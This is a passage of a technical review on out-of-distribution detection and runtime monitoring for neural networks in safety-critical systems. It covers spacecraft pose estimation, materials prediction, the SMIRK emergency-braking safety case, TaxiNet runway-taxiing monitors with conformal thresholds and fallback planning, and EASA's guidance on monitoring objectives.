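The correction makes the disks much larger. In the examples for the 90% target, the median radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The system computes its final estimate by averaging poses sampled from the disks, so the median position error on the lightbox photographs also grew, from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres.

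It also needs photographs of the target in the right light, although not their labels. Chenni and colleagues trained the translation programs on the same photographs they tested on, which no mission could do. ESA, the European Space Agency, says in its description of the SPEED+ competition that mission developers would not normally have such images before deployment. The correction also does not restore the formal guarantee, because the possible shortfall depends on how much the network's errors differ between translated and real images, and measuring that requires labelled real images.

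The benefit of CycleGAN calibration disappeared at a 95% target. Synthetic calibration covered 96.6% of the lightbox photographs and 96.8% of the sunlamp ones, while CycleGAN calibration fell slightly short at 94.5% and 93.7%. Operators would want at least 95% coverage when one spacecraft approaches another, and the team tried no higher target.

A mission that can obtain a few labelled photographs can also train on them. Singh, Chenni and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap*, trained a network on synthetic images plus a small labelled share of the laboratory images. With 5% of the labels, it matched or beat comparison networks that used more labels.

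### Better networks leave fewer errors to catch

Pose networks have become much more accurate since the competition. The 2022 winners had mean rotation errors of 3.19° on the lightbox set and 2.73° on the sunlamp set, and they used some of the laboratory images in training. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, reached 1.17° and 1.56° without training on any laboratory images. They adapted a version of DINOv3 with 840 million weights and combined three such networks, each applied to the image in four rotations.

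This system failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often ones that were nearly black or saturated with glare. Many failures were "flips", in which the network mirrors the points on the almost symmetrical satellite and gets the orientation wrong by more than 30°. A check for implausible distances would catch only one flip in each set, because the others give a believable distance.

The network's confidence did better. Church and Nikolian's networks produce a heatmap for each point and use the height of its peak as a confidence score. An earlier single network of the same size flipped about 15 photographs. Withholding the 2% of photographs with the lowest confidence, about 190, removed every flip. Roughly one alarm in 13 was therefore for a flip, which is a good ratio for such a rare error. However, Church and Nikolian found the 2% figure by looking at the results, and a mission would have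 to set its threshold beforehand.

The accuracy figures are also somewhat favourable because the researchers supplied a correct crop around the satellite and compared settings on the test photographs. When they chose a single network's settings on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half, the errors were similar, at 1.22° and 1.52°. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. On a small computer from a family that has flown in space, one network took half a second for its four rotations, so three networks would take about 1.5 seconds per image.

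### Materials: is the warning signal there at all?

Engineers also use neural networks to predict the properties of materials, such as stiffness, before anyone makes them. A wrong prediction usually wastes an experiment and endangers nobody. But engineers are looking for new materials, so they deliberately give the networks unfamiliar inputs. The networks also predict quantities, as does a network that locates runway corners.

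*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on such networks, using five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials, such as holding out all carbides or all cubic crystals. The networks trained on the larger group, and the detectors had to recognise materials from the smaller one. Dropping cases with too few materials left 264 combinations.

All 15 detectors did about as well as guessing. The best, which compares the direction of a material's feature vector with that of its nearest training example, had an average AUROC of 53.1%. Nearest neighbours had 51.2%, a version of the Mahalanobis distance 51.3% and ViM's residual 50.9%.

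To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both groups, like Li and colleagues' oracle. If the classifier can separate the groups and the detectors can't, the signal is present but the detectors don't extract it. If the classifier fails too, the network has probably discarded the signal. These are the average AUROCs, in per cent:

| Property | Trained classifier | Average of 15 detectors | Best detector |
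|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Shear stiffness | 60.0 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| Bulk stiffness | 49.4 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| Formation energy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Vibration frequency | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the signal is present for the top two properties but not for the other three. Its absence is convincing because the classifier stayed near chance for those three even when the two groups differed substantially in chemical composition. The features therefore did not retain a difference that was present in the input. A more flexible classifier did no better, and the result held for all four network designs.

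The "present" regime is less clear-cut. A statistical test found a clear signal in only 16 of 56 combinations for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear stiffness. In some of those, the classifier separated the groups almost perfectly, but in most of the rest it found little. Comparing the classifier with the best detector instead of the average one shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points, below the team's cutoff for blaming the detectors.

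Their explanation is that a network keeps whatever information helps it predict. Refractive index depends strongly on composition, so information about composition is useful for predicting it. Bulk stiffness depends more on overall quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, so the network can discard information about which elements are present. This is plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain why two kinds of stiffness end up in different regimes.

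Failing to recognise an unfamiliar material often did no harm, because the network's error was larger on the held-out group than on familiar materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations. Within those 153, each doubling of the ratio of held-out error to familiar error was associated with an AUROC about 18 points higher for the best detector, although this trend explains less than half of the variation. The detectors were somewhat better at finding bad predictions than at finding unfamiliar materials. Rejecting the materials they flagged closed 14% to 37% of the gap between random rejection and perfect rejection of the worst predictions.

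The benchmark covers only detectors that use a trained network's features, so it leaves out ensembles, special training and checks on the material itself. Leaving out material checks matters in practice because a rule based on the chemical formula could enforce any of the six composition limits exactly, much as a position check enforces an approach cone.

### SMIRK, where an alarm stops the car from braking

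A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the neural network in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The study is old, but it reports the benefits and drawbacks of its OOD detector unusually openly.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image around the bounding box, and SMIRK does not brake if the reconstruction error is too large. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car stops hard because the network has mistaken a traffic cone or an animal for a person. Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be the more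 severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas the driver has no way to prevent ghost braking.

The operational design domain (ODD) is very narrow: a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Cubes, cones and other simple shapes stood in for unfamiliar objects. The final tests used three human figures and two shapes that were absent from the training images. These are the counts for objects within 80 metres, in 158,066 images:

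| | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 330 | 210 |
| Network with OOD detector | 23 | 2,972 |

The detector removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, or nine for every false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres of the car. The published breakdown by pedestrian type shows that 2,546 of them involved a single figure, a male construction worker. The network had recognised him correctly, but the autoencoder flagged him as too unfamiliar. This problem had not appeared in development tests with two other figures, where the detector added only 20 misses in 105,588 images.

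SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after one false alarm about a pedestrian, it will not brake for that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter. False alarms could therefore affect a larger share of encounters than of images.

The detector nevertheless counts as a success in the safety case because of how the team wrote the requirements. False detections had to stay below 0.1% of images. The network alone failed with 0.21%, and adding the detector reduced this to 0.015%. The miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, but the limit was 7%. Another requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs, but the team compared the results with a limit of 3%. With the detector, this figure rose from 0.13% to 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

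In full simulations, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios where they started 15 or 20 metres away. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker.

When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole image, it responded to nightfall and heavy fog but not to an odd shape on the road, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. Cropping the image to the bounding box solved this. Within 10 metres, the autoencoder could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person, so they switched it off at that range.

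### Objects that never get a box

SMIRK's autoencoder checks only objects that the network has already drawn a bounding box around. Most OOD detectors for object detection have the same limit, and until recently the usual benchmark did not reveal it.

The benchmark takes a network trained on street scenes or everyday objects and runs it on pictures that should contain none of its classes. It counts every box the network draws there as an error and measures how well a detector separates these boxes from boxes on familiar pictures. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports two faults in the benchmark. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures contained people, dining tables and other known objects, so a detector was penalized for accepting a correct box. In many pictures, the network drew no box. For a standard network trained on BDD100k, a collection of driving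 scenes, this happened in 59% of the pictures from one source and 45% from another.

The score leaves out those pictures, although a camel that the network overlooks is as much of a hazard as one it labels a car. A detector that caught 95% of the wrong boxes would look excellent, but in the 59% case it could respond to at most 41% of the pictures.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping pictures by hand and added measures that count how many unfamiliar objects the system finds, ignores or mistakes for known ones. They also sorted the pictures by how closely the unfamiliar objects resemble the training classes, as a fox resembles a dog. Networks were more likely to draw boxes around similar objects than very different ones, but also more likely to mistake them for known objects. They ignored very different objects more often, so a detector that scores boxes may find those the hardest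 to catch.

Some detectors avoid this by scoring every pixel, so an object needs no bounding box. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of this approach, concentrates on unknown obstacles on the road. The tests include animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. Training often relies on artificial examples. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses street scenes with everyday objects pasted in at random sizes and places. As with outlier exposure, the benefit probably depends on how closely the pasted objects resemble those on real roads.

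### Failures in common

In all three settings, as in Guérin and colleagues' experiments, unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers did not always coincide. The best pose system handles nearly every laboratory photograph, although it trained on none. Materials networks were no worse on the held-out group in 111 of 264 combinations. The construction worker was unfamiliar only to the autoencoder.

Settings chosen on one set of images also failed on another. Disks calibrated on synthetic images were too small for photographs, and SMIRK's threshold looked harmless until new figures appeared. False alarms from Sinha and colleagues' driving detector likewise jumped on new routes. An aircraft programme should expect this problem at every new airport or season, and test for it with images that were not used to set the threshold.

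Materials networks and the narrowly trained image classifiers described earlier can learn features that lack the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The spacecraft and car studies did not test for this problem, so it may be more common than the evidence shows.

Other failures depend on the type of network or target. Only object detectors can fail to draw a box around a hazard, which is a problem on runways as well as roads. A pose or materials network always gives an answer. Mirrored poses are a danger mainly with nearly symmetrical targets. SMIRK's design tolerates missed pedestrians because it assumes that a driver is watching the road and can brake. A landing system that rejects its network's output needs an equally dependable alternative and enough time to use it.

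## Does an alarm come early enough for a safe response?

Much of the evidence on timing comes from TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along the painted centreline of a runway or taxiway. Other teams have built their own versions in the X-Plane flight simulator. The main studies date from 2023, which is old for this field, but they are among the few that trace how an alarm affects the aircraft's movement.

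Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, describe a typical version. A camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna photographs the runway ahead. From each image the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, *p*, in metres, and the angle between its heading and the centreline, θ, in degrees. A simple controller turns the two estimates into a steering command:

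$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta})$$

The hats mark estimates. If the aircraft appears to be on one side of the line, or pointing that way, the command turns it back. The aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, and the system has failed if the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

### Accurate estimates can still lead off the runway

Safety depends on where the aircraft ends up, which a test of the estimates' accuracy on single images doesn't measure, because every steering command changes the next image. If the network always places the aircraft a metre too far to the left, the controller settles on a line a metre to the right of the centreline, which is harmless on a wide runway. A large error in one image also does little harm, because at 25 images a second the aircraft rolls only 20 centimetres before the next one. Smaller errors can take the aircraft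 off the runway if each one leads to a slightly worse one.

Gupta and colleagues found some starting positions from which the network's error was above their threshold but the aircraft stayed on the runway, and others from which the error was below the threshold but the aircraft rolled off. Neither changing the threshold nor using an ensemble of five networks solved this. The five networks agreed on wrong answers in some positions and disagreed in others where the aircraft was in no danger.

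One cause of failure is a marking along the side of the runway that the network mistakes for the centreline. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) shows a starting position from which the aircraft follows this marking off the runway in the morning but stays on the runway at night, when the marking is too dark to detect. From another position, the aircraft fails only at night, when the network can't detect the real centreline.

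### Rain on a clear morning

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) tested a change of weather during the run. They trained their version of the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In one demonstration, 20 simulated runs began in clear weather and rain started after 20 seconds. The network's estimates immediately became much worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

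Their monitor is an autoencoder trained on clear-morning images, and its reconstruction error is the score. The designers defined a "perception fault" as an error of more than 1.3 metres in estimated position or 7° in estimated heading, on a runway where the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. After an alarm the aircraft brakes to a stop. It gets its speed from internal sensors, so braking doesn't depend on the camera.

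### A fallback has to be available before the alarm

Braking does not guarantee safety, because the aircraft keeps rolling as it slows down, and its distance from the edge is no longer known once the estimates are unreliable.

Suppose the aircraft brakes at 3 m/s², so that it needs 4.2 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. Just before the alarm, the network estimates that the aircraft is heading 10° away from the centreline. The true angle could be 17°, and the aircraft would then drift 1.2 metres sideways as it stops. Its true distance from the centreline could also be 1.3 metres greater than the estimate. The aircraft can therefore be relied on to stop within the 6-metre limit only if its estimated distance is below about 3.5 metres. If the estimate is higher, even an immediate alarm might come too late.

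Sinha and colleagues build this condition into normal steering. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, their version makes one plan to continue the task and another to reach a "recovery set", a group of states in which the system stays safe without the network, such as standing still on the runway. The second plan may use only the sensors that still work after the network fails, and it must work for every disturbance and estimation error within the agreed limits.

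Both plans begin with the same action, so the aircraft can take that action and still be able to follow the fallback plan. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the aircraft follows the fallback plan, which the program has already computed from the last reliable estimate.

The two-plan controller was tested in two quadrotor simulations. In the first, the drone's vision failed during a landing. An ordinary controller crashed the drone, while the two-plan controller aborted the landing and flew away. In the second, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. A controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure came down on the road. The two-plan controller kept the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had a safe way to land on the far side. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test only the planning. Ganai and colleagues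 also have their quadrotor choose landing places before any alarm, mainly because the language models are slow.

A larger error tolerance makes faults, and therefore stops, less frequent, but it also makes the normal plan more cautious because the fallback has to work despite larger errors.

The safety proof also assumes that the remaining sensors stay accurate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared failure can undermine both the monitor and the fallback. For example, an electrical fault could disable the camera and the speed sensor together.

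### Setting the threshold from recorded faults

The planner guarantees a safe stop only if the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault. Sinha and colleagues limit the share of faults that the monitor misses by setting its threshold with conformal calibration, the technique that Zouzou and colleagues used to enlarge runway boxes.

They first record a number of runs in which the true position is known. For each run that has a perception fault, they keep the autoencoder's score at the moment of the first fault and discard all the others. This gives *n* scores, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, one per faulty run. In use, the monitor raises an alarm at a score *a* if

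$$\frac{\#\{i : a_i > a\} + 1}{n+1} \le 1 - \delta$$

where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. (The method breaks ties at random.) In words, the alarm sounds unless nearly all the recorded faults had higher scores than the current image.

To see how often this misses a fault, imagine a new run from the same conditions, with a first fault that scores *a*. Nothing distinguishes the new fault from the recorded ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if more than (1 − δ)(*n* + 1) − 1 of the recorded scores are higher. Fewer than δ(*n* + 1) + 1 of the places satisfy this condition, and dividing by *n* + 1 gives

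$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

An alarm that comes after the fault counts as a miss, so the bound covers timing as well as detection.

If the designer wants the whole right-hand side to be at most 5%, the term 1/(*n* + 1) has to be smaller than 5%. In general, for a total risk δ, the monitor needs

$$n > \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

recorded faults, which means more than 19 for a risk of 5%. With fewer, the procedure can meet the target only by raising an alarm at every step. With 20 recorded faults, the threshold is the lowest of the 20 scores, and a new fault falls below it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. With 100, it is the fifth lowest, so a single odd run matters much less. The number counts faults, so the designer may have to record many more runs.

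The guarantee holds however poor the detector is. If the score were unrelated to the network's errors, the threshold would be so low that the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, but it would still catch the guaranteed share of faults. A worse detector raises more false alarms, which the bound doesn't limit.

When conditions change between calibration and use, the bound gains a third term:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P')$$

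*P* is the joint distribution of the aircraft's true state, estimated state and score at the first fault during calibration. *P*′ is the distribution of the same quantities in use, provided that no alarm has come earlier. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *P*′ give to any event. If some combination of states and scores accounts for 10% of faults in calibration and 30% in use, TV is at least 0.2, and a guaranteed limit of 5% on the miss rate rises to at least 25%.

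Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tightly bound this term without further assumptions. They make it zero by drawing the weather from the same distribution in both stages, which an airline could not do, and by recording the calibration runs with the same controller. During those runs, a supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback at the first fault.

### What happened in the simulator

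Each simulated run started in clear weather. On average, in a third of the runs, conditions began to worsen between 13 and 19 seconds in and reached full severity within five seconds. The seven possible changes were darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with motion blur, snow on the ground, and falling snow with snow on the ground.

Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of faults it missed stayed within the bound at every setting. The false-alarm rate (stops without any perception fault) was close to zero even with the bound as low as 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway.

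This result is much better than the image monitors achieved on runway detection, partly because of the fallback. But the test was also easy, because the detector only had to separate familiar clear weather from a few changes that also appeared in the calibration runs. About 33 of those 100 runs had bad weather, so even if all of them led to a fault, the data could support a bound of about 3% at best.

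Later taxiing studies also relied on simulation. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the aircraft with a small wheeled robot, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses taxiing as a test case for mathematical verification.

### Two other monitors for TaxiNet

Gupta and colleagues' monitor is meant to predict the failure itself. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) check the internal values of Boeing's network.

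| | Sinha and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Păsăreanu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm should indicate | An error above 1.3 m or 7° | The aircraft will leave the runway | An error above 1 m or 5° |
| Signal | Autoencoder's reconstruction error | Image classifier | Rules on neuron values |
| Response | Brake to a stop | Slow down slightly with each flagged image | Take another image, and abort after repeated failures |

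To label images as dangerous, Gupta and colleagues used reachability analysis, which works backwards from the edge of the runway. For a starting state *x*, let *l* be the distance to the edge, counted as negative once the aircraft is off the runway, and let *x*(τ) be its state after τ seconds under TaxiNet's control. The state is dangerous if

$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 8} l\big(x(\tau)\big) \le 0$$

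which means that the aircraft will leave the runway within eight seconds. The program computes *V* on a grid of about a million states, and it needs the network's output only once for each. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a million runs one by one would take about 70 days, compared with 19 hours for the grid method and 15 for their own version, which replaces the grid with a neural network.

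Gupta and colleagues labelled 240,000 images in this way, from three airports at two times of day and in two kinds of weather, and trained a classifier on them. They tested it at a new time of day and at two new airports, San Francisco and Newark. The classifier flagged 90% to 97% of the dangerous images, with the lowest rates at San Francisco. It also learned that an image near the runway's edge can be dangerous by day but safe at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. It did badly on one test runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had, so the classifier can itself fail on out-of-distribution images.

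The fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image. In a test at one of the three original airports, this reduced the share of starting states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%, a cut of only 29%, although the monitor flagged about 92% of the dangerous images there. The whole system ran at 25 images a second, so the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop if every image were flagged. The response is therefore probably too weak in many cases, and in others the aircraft starts too close to the edge for any response to help. The 29% may also be an overestimate, because a slower aircraft might leave the runway after the analysis has ended.

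Păsăreanu and colleagues used a decision-tree program to extract rules from 5,554 images. One rule sets eight conditions on the values of seven neurons across two layers, and the network made large errors on all 755 images that met it. On another 11,108 images, the rules rejected 17.9%. They caught 34% of the cases in which the network got the broad direction of the heading wrong (calculated from the published counts), about twice as many as random rejection at the same rate would. The average heading error was 6.4° on accepted images and 7.9° on all images. This improvement is modest, but the check takes very little time because it uses values the network already computes.

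### Images that fail together

When an image fails the check, Păsăreanu and colleagues' system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row, ten in their published model. They calculate that it would very rarely abort. Their model gives each new image the same 17.9% chance of failing, whatever happened to the one before, so ten failures in a row have a probability of

$$0.179^{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

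However, images taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical. If whatever spoils the first image also spoils the next nine, the probability is close to 17.9%, about five million times higher. The model also assumes that the aircraft stands still while the camera takes more images. At ten images a second, ten attempts would take one second, during which an aircraft at taxiing speed rolls 5 metres.

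Correlation between images in a run is also why Sinha and colleagues keep only one score per run. Conformal calibration on single images would wrongly treat a run of 500 images as 500 independent pieces of evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues add a conformal threshold to the reachability monitor so that it should catch a chosen share of dangerous images. That share is for images drawn at random from all positions and conditions, so the threshold doesn't limit the share of runs that end off the runway.

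Recent work on robots also calibrates on whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold from the highest score in each successful run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves that a similar method limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. Both methods are easier to use than Sinha and colleagues' procedure because they don't need examples of failure, but they limit only the false alarm rate, not the miss rate.

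*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) notes that five calibration runs are too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. A sixth run has a one in six chance, or 17%, of scoring higher than all five. In the paper's simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed below 9% in most conditions but rose to between 19% and 37% when several conditions changed together.

### How much delay can the aircraft afford?

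A short calculation shows how quickly the margin disappears. Let *B* be the distance from the centreline to the edge, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate. If the aircraft rolls straight towards the edge at an angle θ and brakes without steering, the alarm has to come within

$$t_{\max} = \frac{B - |p|}{v \sin\theta} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds. The first term is the time it takes to reach the edge, and the second allows for the distance it covers while braking. With a limit of 6 metres, a heading of 10°, braking at 3 m/s² and a start on the centreline, an aircraft at 5 metres per second has 6.1 seconds.

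Aircraft often taxi faster than that. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a camera-guided aircraft at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. At that speed, the same calculation leaves half a second. If the wet surface reduces braking to 2 m/s², the result is negative, so the aircraft could not stop in time even with an instant alarm. To keep a fallback available, a planner would have to hold a straighter course or slow down beforehand.

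Some monitors are slow by design, because they collect evidence before raising an alarm. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a small network to tell new data from old. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than guessing. After *n* attempts with *S*ₙ correct answers, they calculate

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\big((1+e)/2\big)^n}$$

and raise an alarm when *M*ₙ reaches 100. The chance of this ever happening without a real change is at most 1%.

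Each correct answer multiplies *M*ₙ by about 1.46, so the alarm needs at least 13 correct answers, however obvious the change is. On X-Plane taxiing images, the alarm took an average of 14.9 attempts to detect added camera noise and 21.7 to detect a new airport. An older method took 38.1 and 62.8 attempts, respectively. Lowering the threshold to 10 would reduce the minimum from 13 correct answers to 7 but raise the false-alarm limit to 10%.

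These delays are measured in attempts, not seconds, and Hindy and colleagues' framework treats a whole taxi run as one item. This kind of monitor is better suited to maintenance than to emergency braking. It can also help identify the cause, because one copy checks the images and another the network's outputs. If only the images have changed, the camera may need replacing. If the outputs have changed too, the aircraft may be at an unfamiliar airport, and the network may need more training data.

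Robotics researchers now measure alarm delay. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares alarm times with the moment a robot's task starts to go wrong. In one setting, an existing monitor's alarms were late by an average of 27% of the run's length. *RESCUE* (2026) instead looks for the last moment at which an intervention could still save the task. That moment often came early, so an alarm at a random time would have been too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures for one type of robot controller.

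Some failures happen so fast that even a good monitor can give very little warning. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) predicted every fall of a walking robot in the paper's tests, but under the hardest pushes the average warning was 0.58 seconds. That may be long enough for a robot to protect itself as it falls, but a pilot would need more time to look up, understand the problem and take over.

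### The cost of a needless stop

Lowering the threshold makes alarms earlier but also more frequent, and a fallback has its own risks. For example, an aircraft that stops on a runway may block another that is about to land.

Sinha and colleagues' near-zero false-alarm rate excludes some needless stops. In up to a fifth of the runs that the monitor stopped, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. Nearly all of those runs probably had a real perception fault that did no harm. Their system cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief problem such as a passing shower ends the run.

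Gupta and colleagues' fallback, by contrast, returns the aircraft to normal control as soon as an image looks safe. A single false alarm therefore does little harm, but the braking is so gentle that it often fails to prevent an accident. A designer could combine the two fallbacks by slowing the aircraft at the first alarm and stopping it if the alarms continue. Slowing early also leaves more time for the next decision. The second stage would still have to begin while the aircraft has room to stop, and false alarms that occur together could trigger it just as easily as a real emergency.

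The false-alarm rate can also be much higher in use than in calibration. In *RESCUE*, one monitor had a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 26.5%. Sinha and colleagues' bound covers only missed faults, so it would not reveal such a change.

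## What do aviation regulators ask for?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, has published objectives for what a monitor on a neural network should be able to do. As of September 2026, EASA's AI-specific texts were still advisory or proposed, and the monitoring objectives did not specify how well a monitor must perform to pass.

### EASA's monitoring objectives

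EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). Its use cases include a camera-based landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. In its monitoring objectives, the "applicant" is the company that seeks approval, and the "AI/ML constituent" is the part of the system that contains the learned model.

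| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate how much confidence its output deserves | "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty" |
| EXP-05 | Check its inputs | "within the specified ODD boundaries" |
| EXP-06 | Check its outputs | "within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries" |
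| EXP-07 | Check that the confidence is high enough | "within the specified operational level of confidence" |
| EXP-08 | Supply the results of these checks for recording | "in the list of data to be recorded" |

EXP-05 comes closest to asking for an OOD detector, because it applies to inputs "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Checking a range is easy, and the approach-cone rules in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment do it with a few comparisons. Checking a distribution is harder. Suppose most training images show the runway from within 1° of its centreline, but mountains near one airport force every aircraft to approach from 3.5° to the side. A range check with a 4° limit would pass every image from that airport, even though their distribution is very different from that of the training images.

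A detector could flag such images one by one, or a slower test could notice the change over many flights. EASA seems to want something like the slower test as well. Its text gives drift in the inputs from the original assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) as an example of what the designer should look for in recorded data.

EXP-06 is difficult for a different reason. The system can't measure its own error in flight because the right answer isn't known, so it has to rely on an indirect check, such as whether the four runway corners fit a runway of the known size. EXP-07 depends on EXP-05, because a confidence figure is of little use unless the input check has already caught the images for which that figure is unreliable.

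Under the concept paper, moving an approved network to a new computer requires no new data collection or labelling, but the monitoring objectives apply again. They also apply again after a change of installation, application or development environment. Reapplying them is sensible because detectors that worked on one network or at one location have often failed on another.

Recordings are meant to support accident investigation, the airline's safety monitoring and the designer's continuing assessment. For accident investigation, an airborne system should store its data in crashworthy memory. The recordings should be good enough to reconstruct the inputs and outputs before and during any deviation from expected behaviour. They could therefore eventually provide real examples of the unfamiliar inputs that developers now have to simulate.

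All of this is advisory. The paper's foreword states that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA may refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle a particular issue in one certification project, so a manufacturer might have to address the objectives long before they become rules.

### CoDANN II and a network that spots other aircraft

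EASA worked on OOD detection earlier in a joint project with Daedalean. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes this work, which took place from July 2020 to May 2021. An earlier project had produced the "W-shaped" development process, which takes the usual sequence of requirements, design and testing and adds stages for managing data, training the network and checking the trained network.

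According to Cima and colleagues, "an essential prerequisite" for performance on unseen data is that inputs fit the distribution identified from the requirements during development. Most detectors instead compare inputs with the training data. If the requirements include snow-covered ground but the training images contain none, a snowy image is in-distribution under the requirements but out-of-distribution relative to the training data. An alarm on that image would reveal a gap in the training data, even though the aircraft is operating as intended.

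The detector has a specific job in the safety assessment. Tests on held-out data can support a claim that a network's error rate is at most ε, but only for inputs from the tested distribution. The detector is there to protect that condition. If a share π of inputs comes from elsewhere and the detector misses a share *m* of those, then

$$P(\text{undetected error}) \le (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon + \pi m$$

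where the second term assumes the worst, that the network gets every missed OOD input wrong. With ε at 0.1%, π at 1% and *m* at 60%, the bound is about 0.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the missed OOD inputs. Making the network more accurate on familiar images would hardly lower it.

The project's example is a network that finds other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues chose it for its potential safety benefit and because more autonomous aircraft may need it. Their analysis covers monitoring, the link between the network and a tracker, and a functional hazard assessment, which identifies how a function can fail and how serious each failure would be. They also consider how to divide assurance levels between the network and the other components.

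Missed detections are harder to monitor in traffic detection than in landing. If a landing system gets no runway box, something is wrong, because the image should contain a runway. An empty sky is normal, so the output for a missed aircraft is the same as for an empty sky, and a monitor that scores boxes has no box to score. A tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, can bridge a short gap after the network has found an aircraft, but it can't follow one that the network never found. A small aircraft would probably also change the image too little to trigger a check on the whole image.

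CoDANN II is not binding either. Its disclaimer rules out any expectation about future certification.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into regulation to respond to the requirements for high-risk AI in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation safety law.

EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. The first two are a general framework and generic guidance for it. The third adapts the rules for the areas of aviation named in the Act, and the fourth does the same for other areas, such as aerodromes. The list of regulations to amend has 17 entries, from aircraft design to ground handling.

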